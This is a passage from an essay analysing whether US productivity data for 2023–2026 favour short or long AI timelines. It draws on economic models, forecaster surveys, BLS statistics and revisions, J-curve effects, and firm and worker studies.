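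Epoch AI's default settings also allow a rough calculation of what happens without the $25 trillion. In the model, AI can do 20% of tasks after a training run about 70,000 times larger than the largest at the start of 2025, counting better algorithms as extra size. Letting models work longer on each task can make up for a factor of about 300, so training would have to grow about 230-fold. At the tenfold annual growth that Aschenbrenner described, this would take a little under two and a half years, so AI would reach 20% of tasks in about mid-2027. With realistic investment, most of the boom that the model predicts for 2026 would therefore come later.

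Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's results less extreme by adding three features: investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't move to new tasks. The first two reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, still far above the actual figure. With all three, growth reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that they couldn't fully explain why actual investment was so much lower than in the model.

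Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions, and its documentation describes them as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as Epoch AI's own forecasts. Some assumptions make growth too fast. For example, GATE lets AI replace human labor in every task without needing robots, and it leaves out the time technology takes to spread. Others make growth too slow, since the model has no technological progress outside AI and no rapid self-improvement through software alone. I would trust such a model to show that explosive growth is possible under fairly standard economics, but not to predict its timing to within two years.

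### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people directly what would happen to the economy if AI advanced very quickly. Karger and colleagues report forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, so the sample may be unusual. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to allow for this.

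Every group's median forecast for US GDP growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year, above the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but they expected slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of chips and power to hold back growth.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and superforecasters 12.6%. A short-timeline world requires neither robots nor low costs, so these forecasters might give it a higher chance.

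If the rapid scenario happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year over 2025 to 2029, with an 80% range from 1.2% to 5.5%. AI experts and superforecasters expected 3.7%. (The economists' better-known figure of 3.5% is for the years just before 2050.)

### Why the conditional forecast matters

The 3.3% forecast is more useful for the likelihood ratio than the headline forecast of 2.5%, because it describes something close to a short-timeline world. Economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance, so the headline forecast mostly describes worlds without it, and comparing that forecast with actual growth would reveal very little about timelines. The headline forecast could be exactly right even if the economists were wrong about what rapid progress would do.

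The strength of the evidence from growth data depends heavily on the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose that growth over a few years is normally distributed around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and that actual growth exactly matches the long-timeline forecast. If short timelines implied 8 points of extra growth, the likelihood ratio of short to long timelines would be practically zero, which would settle the debate. If they implied 0.8 points more, as the economists' forecasts suggest, the ratio would be about 0.5. If they implied only 0.2 points more, it would be 0.96, and the data would be nearly useless for distinguishing the two views.

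The 0.8 points can't simply be carried over to 2026, for two reasons, which have opposite effects on the estimate. The first is that GDP growth understates productivity growth if fewer people work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 in the rapid scenario. For a population of constant size, that means about 1.1% fewer workers each year. They attributed roughly half of the decline through 2050 to AI. If half of the decline by 2030 is also due to AI, AI's effect on labor productivity growth is nearer 1.4 points a year than 0.8.

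But those 1.4 points are an average over five years, and AI in the rapid scenario is much better in 2029 than in 2025. That average would mean about 0.2 points in 2025 and 0.5 in 2026 if AI's contribution doubled every year, or 1.4 points from the start if it stayed constant. The survey is therefore compatible with both early and late diffusion, and it doesn't show which is more likely.

Respondents could already see some of the 2025 data, so the survey doesn't count as a prediction about that year. The economists might also be wrong about what rapid progress would do. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive. This makes it hard to calculate a precise likelihood ratio, which requires an estimate of that effect.

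### Expected AI contributions for 2023–2026

The table at the end of this section shows AI's expected contribution to average annual labor productivity growth from 2023 to 2026, in percentage points. Each range is meant to contain the true figure about 80% of the time. The figures include gains from using AI but not from data center construction, which would add about the same amount to every row because the money has already been spent.

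For the long-timeline world, Acemoglu's forecast is a natural lower limit and Aghion and Bunel's a natural upper one. Both cover ten years, and adoption usually starts slowly. If a fifth of the gain came in the first four years, and investment kept up with it, Acemoglu's forecast would imply about 0.05 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's about 0.6. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues falls between them, at a little under 0.2, so a center of 0.2 seems reasonable.

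The figure for the late-diffusion variant should be slightly higher, because AI in a short-timeline world has probably become more capable by 2026 and businesses will be using some of that added capability. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues implies about 0.4 points a year up to mid-2026. The survey's rapid scenario implies just under 0.2 points if AI's contribution was negligible before 2025 and doubles every year from then. *AI 2027* could imply as much as 0.8 points once investment has caught up, but only at the top of its range and on a faster schedule than in most short-timeline worlds.

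Early diffusion is the hardest to quantify because its definition requires only a noticeable effect. Spreading the survey's 1.4 points evenly over 2025 to 2029 gives 0.7 points a year for 2023 to 2026, again assuming nothing before 2025. Interpolating GATE's default run puts growth 5 to 10 points above normal in 2026 alone, which averages 1.3 to 2.5 points a year over the four years. That run depends on investment that never happened, so it should be the top of the range rather than the center.

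| World | Center (assumed) | Range (assumed) | Sourced figures behind the entry | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | TFP gains of 0.07 and 0.68 points a year, from MIT Stone Center; AI use in mid-2026, from Korinek and colleagues | A fifth of the ten-year gain arrives in the first four years |
| Short timeline, late diffusion | 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 | The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues; 3.3% growth under rapid progress, from Karger and colleagues; a quarter of remote-work jobs by October 2027, from *AI 2027* | AI's contribution at least doubles every year |
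| Short timeline, early diffusion | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 | The same 3.3% growth forecast; 23% world growth in 2027, from Potlogea and Ho | Gains start by 2025; US growth resembles world growth in GATE |

The central estimates for a long timeline and for late diffusion are only 0.1 percentage points apart, less than the usual revision to a single quarter's productivity figure, so the two are realistically impossible to distinguish in national statistics. The central estimate for early diffusion is 0.8 points above the one for a long timeline. Over four years, that difference would leave output per hour more than 3% higher than under a long timeline.

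## What official productivity statistics recorded from 2023 to 2026

US labor productivity grew by about 2.3% a year from 2023 to 2026. This was faster than in the 2010s, slower than during the Internet boom, and close to the average since 1947. The 2.3% could easily be half a percentage point away from the underlying trend, which makes it hard to tell early diffusion from a long timeline, since the growth rates they imply are only 0.8 points apart.

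### Growth year by year

The table shows annual percentage growth in the nonfarm business sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figures for 2021 to 2023 in March 2026 and updated those for 2024 and 2025 in August.

| Year | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 2022 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
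| 2025 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson attributes most of the pandemic's rise and fall in productivity to changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. The fall in 2022 therefore probably doesn't mean that Americans got worse at their jobs. When restaurants closed, for example, most people still working had jobs with higher output per hour, so the average rose even if nobody had become more efficient. The average fell again when restaurants reopened.

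Productivity grew at an annualized 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, 2.1% in the second and 3.6% in the third. The second-quarter figure was still 1.4% in September, according to Newsroom America, but had risen to 2.1% by the November release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The third-quarter figure is a first estimate, and McBride's *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026* (2026) lists no revision to it among the releases due in the week of December 7.

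The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports productivity growth of 2.1% for the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. If we use that as the full-year figure for 2026, growth from 2023 to 2026 averaged (2.0 + 3.0 + 2.1 + 2.1) / 4 = 2.3% a year.

Factories contributed little to overall productivity growth. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5% a year since the end of 2019, and it grew at an annualized 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Newsroom America reports. This is weak evidence about AI either way, since most of the work today's models can do is office work.

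### The choice of starting date

Anyone who wants a bigger or smaller acceleration can get one by changing the starting date.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1995 to 2004 | Nearly 3.0% | Syverson |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
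| Mid-2022 to 2026 | About 2.2% | Syverson |
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% | Batten |

The last row comes from Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, which measures from when growth began to pick up. That is a natural choice for describing an acceleration, but it also guarantees a favorable figure.

The size of the recent speedup in productivity, calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics index levels, depends on the start date. Output per hour grew by about 1.6% a year from the end of 2019 to the first quarter of 2023, much as it had in the 2010s, and by about 2.6% a year over the next three and a quarter years. The speedup follows the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the earlier period also includes the worst of the pandemic. Starting the later period in mid-2022, as Syverson does, lowers its growth rate to about 2.2%.

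The timing of growth within the later period also suggests that AI was not the main cause. Productivity grew by 3.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2024, when far fewer firms used AI than do now, and by 2.1% in the latest year, when the models were much better. If AI had been the main cause, growth should have risen as AI spread, unless something else was pulling it down.

Syverson also doubts that AI explains the beginning of the pickup, because AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. He offers another explanation that fits the dates. As the pandemic eased, Americans changed jobs and started businesses at an unusually high rate, which may have moved many of them into more productive work. He doesn't rule out AI as a later contributor, because by 2025 AI infrastructure spending was plainly visible in the national investment figures.

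Syverson calculates that a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. Even if AI caused all of that 0.7-point rise, its effect would be smaller than that of earlier general purpose technologies, which are inventions such as electricity and computers that are useful in almost every industry. He estimates that those added 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two. The 5 to 10 points that some AI enthusiasts talk about would be unprecedented in any whole economy.

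### Total factor productivity

Syverson reports that total factor productivity (TFP), like labor productivity, grew slowly in the 2010s and has grown faster since mid-2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put TFP growth at 0.8% for 2025.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure shows lower TFP growth, only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, partly because the bank adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Suppose a restaurant serves 20% more customers on a busy night with the same cooks and the same kitchen. Its output per hour and its TFP as usually measured both rise 20%, because the hours and equipment haven't changed. But the restaurant hasn't found a better way to cook, and the gain will disappear on the next quiet night. The San Francisco Fed tries to remove such gains. It can't observe effort directly, so it infers effort from changes in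 the length of the working week, assuming that firms that need more from their staff usually ask for both longer hours and harder work.

Labor productivity grew by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If capital and workforce skills contributed 1.3 percentage points, as they did in 2025, roughly 1.6 points remain. Judging by the San Francisco Fed's figure, nearly all of that came from working people and machines harder. Growth of that kind can't continue for long, because there is a limit to how hard people and machines can work.

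Still, the adjusted figure of 0.07% covers only one year, depends on a rough estimate of something no agency measures, and combines data from two agencies. It is a good reason to doubt that the latest year's growth reflects better technology, but it is weak evidence about the whole period since 2023.

### Revisions

The bureau keeps revising its figures for quarters that ended long ago. The table compares earlier estimates of annualized growth with the latest ones, which date from August 2026 except the one for the second quarter of 2026.

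| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.8%, after a spell at 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The average change, up or down, is about 0.9 points, which is larger than the gap between the 2010s and the years since mid-2022.

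Most of the upward revision to productivity growth in the third quarter of 2024 came from a lower estimate of hours worked. RTTNews' *U.S. Q3 Labor Productivity Growth Unrevised* reported at the time that output had risen 3.5% and hours 1.2%. The bureau now puts the increases at 3.9% and 0.2%. It estimates hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers, which it corrects once a year against a much fuller count of jobs. The March 2026 correction lowered hours in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but did not change output.

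In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. It has since revised that figure to 2.5%, so the latest figure of 2.1% now shows a slight slowdown, where before the revision it would have shown a slight improvement. People who complained in the summer of 2025 that AI wasn't showing up in the statistics were looking at four-quarter growth of 1.5%, which has since been revised to 2.1%.

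Averages over several years are much steadier. The March correction and one new quarter of data raised the bureau's estimate of the productivity growth rate since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, and by August it was 2.1%. The figure for 2024 as a whole rose by 0.2 points. A reasonable allowance for future revisions to the four-year average is therefore about 0.2 points in either direction.

### Random variation

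Productivity growth would fluctuate even if it were measured perfectly, because output per hour is affected by things unrelated to the underlying trend, such as storms, strikes, interest rates and the timing of big orders.

The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the 4.9% productivity growth first reported for the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. Growth was 0.8% two quarters later, so a single quarter's rate is weak evidence of AI's effect.

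The standard deviation measures the typical size of these swings. For the 11 quarterly growth rates from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, it is about 1.9 points. If each quarter's swing is independent of the others, the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of quarters:

- one quarter: 1.9 points
- four quarters: 1.9 / √4 ≈ 1.0 point
- sixteen quarters: 1.9 / √16 ≈ 0.5 points

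Annual growth rates are a useful check, though there are only five from 2021 to 2025. Their standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points, or 0.5 without 2022. The choice of a figure in this range depends on whether 2022 was a fluke or another shock like the pandemic is always possible. One point a year is a fair compromise, and it again gives a standard deviation of 1.0 / √4 = 0.5 points for a four-year average.

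The quarterly swings may not be fully independent. The first quarter was the weakest of both 2024 and 2025, and is the weakest of 2026 so far, even though the bureau seasonally adjusts the data. If strong quarters tend to follow weak ones, the swings partly cancel out within each year, and 0.5 is a bit too high.

Observed productivity growth from 2023 to 2026 averaged 2.3% a year, almost exactly halfway between the 1.5% of the 2010s and the nearly 3.0% of 1995 to 2004. With a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, there is about an 80% chance that the underlying trend was between 1.7% and 2.9%, and a 95% chance that it was between 1.3% and 3.3%. Four years of data therefore can't rule out either a continuation of the old slow trend or the start of a boom like that of the 1990s.

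A forecast made in 2022 of the average would have needed a wider margin, because nobody knew what the trend would be even without AI. That trend has varied between about 1.5% and 3% across eras. If this adds a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7 points, the same as in the earlier comparison of economists' forecasts. A likelihood ratio should use this wider figure, because the ratio depends on how probable the data were in advance.

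### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics also contain a kind of error that more years of data wouldn't remove. A business that adopts AI has to train its staff, redesign its processes and decide who does what. These efforts are investments, because the business pays for them now and benefits later, but accountants rarely record them that way. If a company pays ten employees to build an office, the national accounts count the office as output, but if it pays them to reorganize claims handling around AI, the accounts include their hours and no output. Measured productivity then falls, even though the company has made something valuable.

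Later the error reverses. The employees go back to ordinary work, whose output is counted, and the new way of working makes everybody more productive. Measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, so its graph over time looks a bit like the letter J.

In the invented example below, output per hour would stay at 100 without AI. True growth includes the reorganization as output, valued at what those hours would otherwise have produced.

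| Year | Hours spent reorganizing | Gain from earlier reorganizing | Measured output per hour | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 98.0 | −2.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% | 97.0 | −1.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 98.9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 103.9 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 108.0 | 4.0% | 1.9% |

A reader of the official figures would conclude in year 2 that AI was making the economy worse, and in year 4 that it was nearly twice as useful as it really was.

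Measured growth is correct in year 3, even though firms are still spending 4% of their hours on reorganizing. That is because growth depends on changes:

measured growth ≈ true growth − increase in unmeasured investment as a share of output

A constant amount of unmeasured investment lowers the level of measured productivity but does not change its growth rate, so the J-curve can hide growth only while firms put a rising share of their effort into reorganizing.

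TFP has a second error. Once the new processes are in use, they are a kind of capital, but the statistics don't count them as inputs. Their contribution is therefore attributed to efficiency, which makes measured TFP growth too high. Labor productivity doesn't have this error because hours are its only input.

Syverson, who developed the idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, reports that with earlier technologies, statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, by a cumulative 10% or more. An error of 10% spread evenly over 12 years would lower measured growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. By coincidence, that is about the gap between the central estimates for early diffusion and a long timeline. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where AI is on its curve.

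The J-curve could hide most of the 0.3 points expected under late diffusion, but it probably couldn't hide a boom. Hiding one point of growth a year for four years would require unmeasured investment to rise by about 4% of output. That is as if every worker in the country had begun to spend an hour and a half of a 40-hour week on retraining and reorganizing for AI. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, executives spent only about that long each week using AI at all. Hiding a quarter of a point would take less than 25 minutes per worker each week, which is much more plausible.

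The J-curve theory is hard to test because its supporters can explain weak growth as the dip and strong growth as the climb. The dip may last more than ten years, so no figure from 2026 can disprove the theory. US productivity growth rose in 2023 and 2024, when the theory on its own would have predicted a dip. Other causes may have outweighed the dip, but nothing in the data requires a J-curve to explain it.

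### Which results are null

Output per hour rose by an average of more than 2% a year, 0.8 percentage points faster than in the 2010s. If the underlying trend had not changed, random variation would have produced a gap that large slightly less than one time in ten. The trend probably did change, but the evidence does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

There was no productivity boom, however. Growth since the end of 2019 equals the average since 1947, and the margin of error is far too narrow to include a 5% trend, let alone the 9% that Musk's forecast would require. This is the strongest evidence in the record against a boom. The San Francisco Fed's figure of 0.07% is closer to zero, but it covers all sources of efficiency over one year, so AI could have raised efficiency while something else lowered it.

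The share of output that goes to workers fell sharply, from 53.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. Replacing workers with machines would lower this share, but so would anything that let prices rise faster than wages. Hourly pay did not keep up with inflation over the four quarters in which productivity rose 2.2%.

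None of these totals measures the effect of AI, which depends on how fast productivity would have grown without it. If productivity would have grown at 1.5%, as in the 2010s, AI and everything else that changed added 0.8 points, close to the 1.0 expected under early diffusion. If it would have grown at 2.1%, the average since 1947, they added only 0.2 points, as we would expect in a long-timeline world. Both baselines are reasonable, and we can't tell from the national totals which is right.

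## How much of the measured growth can be traced to AI

AI probably added about 0.3 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth in 2025 and 2026, though anything from 0.1 to 0.7 is plausible. Nobody measures this contribution directly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that the national accounts have no line for AI. Researchers instead compare periods, industries or workers that used different amounts of AI, or ask executives how it has affected their companies. These approaches have different flaws, so the estimate depends a good deal on whether each one is likely to overstate or understate AI's contribution.

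### Timing and expert judgment

In a November 2026 Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, so the paper has little evidence about the second half of the year. They also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which makes a large effect hard to believe, however good the models are.

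This timing argument, which Syverson also makes, doesn't rule out a contribution from AI now, because one cause can fade while another grows. Suppose people changing jobs after the pandemic added 0.7 percentage points to growth in 2023 but only 0.3 in 2026, while AI's contribution rose from nothing to 0.4. Growth would be 0.7 points above its old rate in both years, and it would look like a single acceleration that began before AI contributed anything. There is no evidence that this happened, but the national totals would look the same if it had.

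Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, is slightly more positive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he writes that he believes a small productivity gain from AI is beginning, and that the signs are there "if you squint", though they are debatable and not large. This is an opinion, not a numerical estimate, but Furman follows the data closely and had five more months of it than the Federal Reserve Board economists.

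Most of Furman's article is about how AI raises spending, which is easy to confuse with a productivity gain. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, and gains in AI stocks have made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, Furman estimates that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, and that the construction and stock market booms together had raised it by 0.6%. The effect of construction is small because he assumes that 75% of the extra investment is spent on imports, which don't add to GDP. An earlier estimate of his, cited by The Economist, makes AI sound far more important to the economy. It attributes roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related investment.

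None of this extra demand requires anybody to use AI at work, but it may have raised measured productivity a little. In Furman's model, the two booms lower unemployment by about 0.3 points, which means roughly 0.3% more people in work. If GDP is 0.6% higher and employment 0.3% higher, output per worker is about 0.3% higher. The investment boom began in mid-2024, so the gain is a little over 0.1 points a year, or less if people also worked longer hours. An economist who attributed all unexplained growth to people using AI would also be counting this gain.

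### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most. Syverson tested this in his paper for the Economic Innovation Group. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then compared the change in that contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of the sector's firms that had adopted AI by 2025, giving larger employers more weight. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

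The relationship between AI adoption and faster productivity growth was positive but weak enough to be due to chance, and it more than doubled in strength when retail was excluded. Retail shows that a big sector can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. There is no good reason to think it is the only such sector, and others might make AI's effect look larger than it is. Syverson's later period starts three years before ChatGPT, so it includes the shift to remote work in 2020. The sectors that have adopted the most AI have many office jobs that people could do from home, so a lasting gain from remote work would look like a gain from AI.

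In the main model of the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became pervasive. Luck's comparison for CSIS, which runs only to 2024, found no link between productivity and any of six measures of AI exposure. The industry evidence therefore mildly supports an effect of AI on productivity, at best.

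Comparing sectors also can't reveal a gain that all of them share. If AI added half a percentage point to growth in every sector, Syverson's relationship between AI adoption and growth would be zero. This is probably a minor problem, because AI use varies a lot between sectors.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers, grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% for the whole economy. Output per worker nearly always grows faster in this sector than in the rest of the economy, but its growth there has averaged only 7.68% a year since 2010.

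The sector grew about 6 points faster than usual. It employs only 1.8% of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each of them produces about four times as much as the average worker, which makes the sector roughly 7% of real output. Its extra growth therefore adds about 0.4 points to national growth. If AI caused all of it, AI's contribution through this sector alone would be larger than most economists find for the whole economy.

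AI tools very probably did not make the sector's workers that much better at their jobs. The sector includes data centers, which produce a lot of output with expensive machines and few employees. A company that opens one raises output per worker even if its staff do not use AI tools.

The AI industry's sales to other companies also count as those companies' costs. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI subscriptions and its own billings stay the same. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by up to $1 million, the law firm's falls by $1 million, and total GDP does not rise. National productivity rises only if the law firm does more or better work. The 0.4 points is therefore the most that the information sector's unusual growth could have added to national growth. One year's growth in one sector is also a noisy figure.

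### Asking executives

Another approach is to ask executives, who know things about their own firms that national statistics don't record. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% of executives, and 91% of those in the US, said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

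The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large negative effect to a large positive one, with 5% as the boundary between small and large. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average gain was 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. Only 11% of executives reported any effect. The average among them was about 2.6%, so most of them must have chosen "small".

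This method probably gives too low a figure, because an executive is unlikely to notice a small gain. A firm whose staff save ten minutes a week has become about 0.4% more productive, but its finance department couldn't separate that from the effects of new customers, staff turnover and price changes. If the firms that reported no effect had really gained 0.5% on average, the overall gain would be 0.29 + 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.7%, which is nearly 0.25 points a year instead of 0.1.

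The same executives predicted a much larger average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and US executives predicted 2.25%, or 0.75 points a year. Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives in their panels forecast their own sales and employment fairly accurately a year ahead. That gives some reason to trust their AI predictions, but executives can't check these each year as they do their sales forecasts, because they never find out how much they would have sold without AI.

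Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, got higher numbers from a survey of 734 US financial executives in late 2025. They asked how much AI had changed each company's revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. By this measure, AI raised productivity by 0.6% in 2025, and the executives expected a further 1.8% in 2026.

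Baslandze and colleagues also asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker, and the answers for 2025 were about as high as the 1.8% implied for 2026. The gain executives believed they had seen was therefore around three times the gain suggested by their own revenue and employment figures. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably come later, since firms are still experimenting and some improvements in quality haven't reached sales. Executives may instead have overestimated how much AI was helping. Their firms' revenue in 2026 will be a fair test of the two explanations.

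Even the 0.6% is probably too high for the economy as a whole, because the survey measures revenue. Suppose a travel agency uses AI to write better advertisements and takes $1 million of bookings from a rival. Its revenue per worker rises and the rival's falls, but the country books the same number of holidays. An executive at the agency would report a gain from AI, while an executive at the rival wouldn't know AI was the cause and wouldn't report a loss. Such transfers could make up a large part of the reported gain. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains were most strongly associated with developing products and reaching customers, and had no robust association with cutting costs.

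The 1.8% expected for 2026 also looks high compared with what companies planned to spend. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. The US economy produces about $143,000 per worker, according to the St. Louis Fed's figures, and 1.8% of that is nearly $2,600. That would be a return of seven to ten times the median spending within the year. The average return would be lower because a few companies spend far more than the median, but a forecast that requires returns like that deserves some skepticism.

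The results of the two surveys differ by more than their dates can explain. US executives in the larger survey reported a smaller gain over three years than the financial executives reported for 2025 alone. The questions differed, and the financial executives had more answers to choose from. Their smallest positive option was 1% to 5%, which Baslandze and colleagues would have counted as 3%. A firm that gained 1% and chose that option would therefore be counted as gaining three times as much as it did.

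### Following workers in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish administrative records rather than executives' opinions. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of each person's earnings and hours.

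One study compared the earnings and hours of people who had adopted chatbots with those of similar people who had not, before and after chatbots became available. If adopters' earnings had grown by 9% and non-adopters' by 8%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said chatbots saved them a lot of time, earned no more than they otherwise would have.

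Humlum and Vestergaard's study is the most careful of the group. They studied workers' pay and hours rather than output, because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022. The study therefore doesn't prove that AI had no effect on productivity, though people often cite it as proof. If an accountant finishes 3% more work in the same hours for the same salary, her firm's productivity rises, but the study wouldn't detect the change.

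*Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reported that chatbots saved an average of 3% of working time and that little of the gain reached wages. If workers received a third of a 3% gain, their earnings would rise by 1%, well within the range that the 2026 version can't rule out. The null result on pay is therefore compatible with a gain in output large enough to matter to economists.

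The result for hours is more informative. Productivity can rise because people produce more or work fewer hours, and in Denmark hours did not fall. Any gain must have gone into more output, better output or easier work. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, which suggests that more of it went into work than into breaks, though users may be reluctant to report taking longer breaks.

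Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI, such as checking what it has written. Around 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks of this kind. Correcting a chatbot's mistakes reduces the time saved, but learning to use AI well is an unmeasured investment, so some of the benefit could arrive later, as in the J-curve.

The records stop in December 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents. The study provides strong evidence about how early chatbots affected pay but little direct evidence about 2025 and 2026.

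### Multiplying hours of use by time saved

Large gains in particular tasks can coexist with small gains across the economy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship but found gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

In early 2026 The Economist estimated the productivity gain from all uses of generative AI, using the same kind of multiplication as in Hulten's theorem. It started with an estimate by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues that the share of US working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. A review of studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15% to 30% when people use generative AI.

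Multiplying the 1.6-point increase in the share of hours by 15% gives 0.24 points, and multiplying it by 30% gives 0.48. These figures roughly match The Economist's estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity growth over the past year.

The Economist called its own estimate "almost certainly too generous" because it assumes that people put all the time they save to good use. Some may rest instead, and others may produce documents nobody needs or low-quality work that a colleague has to fix. Some evidence also suggests that people who use AI work longer hours, which would lower output per hour unless their output rose by even more.

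The 15% to 30% estimate may also be too high for an average hour of use. Researchers tend to study jobs where they expect AI to help, such as answering customers' questions, and an hour counted as involving AI might include only five minutes with a chatbot.

But parts of the calculation are too low. The share of hours rose by 1.6 points in well under a year. If that rise took eight months, the same pace over a full year would give a gain of 0.36 to 0.72 points. The calculation also counts the hours people spend using AI rather than the work the AI does. Somebody who gives an agent a job at noon and collects the result at five may report only ten minutes of AI use. This hardly mattered in 2024, but it matters more now that agents can finish some tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

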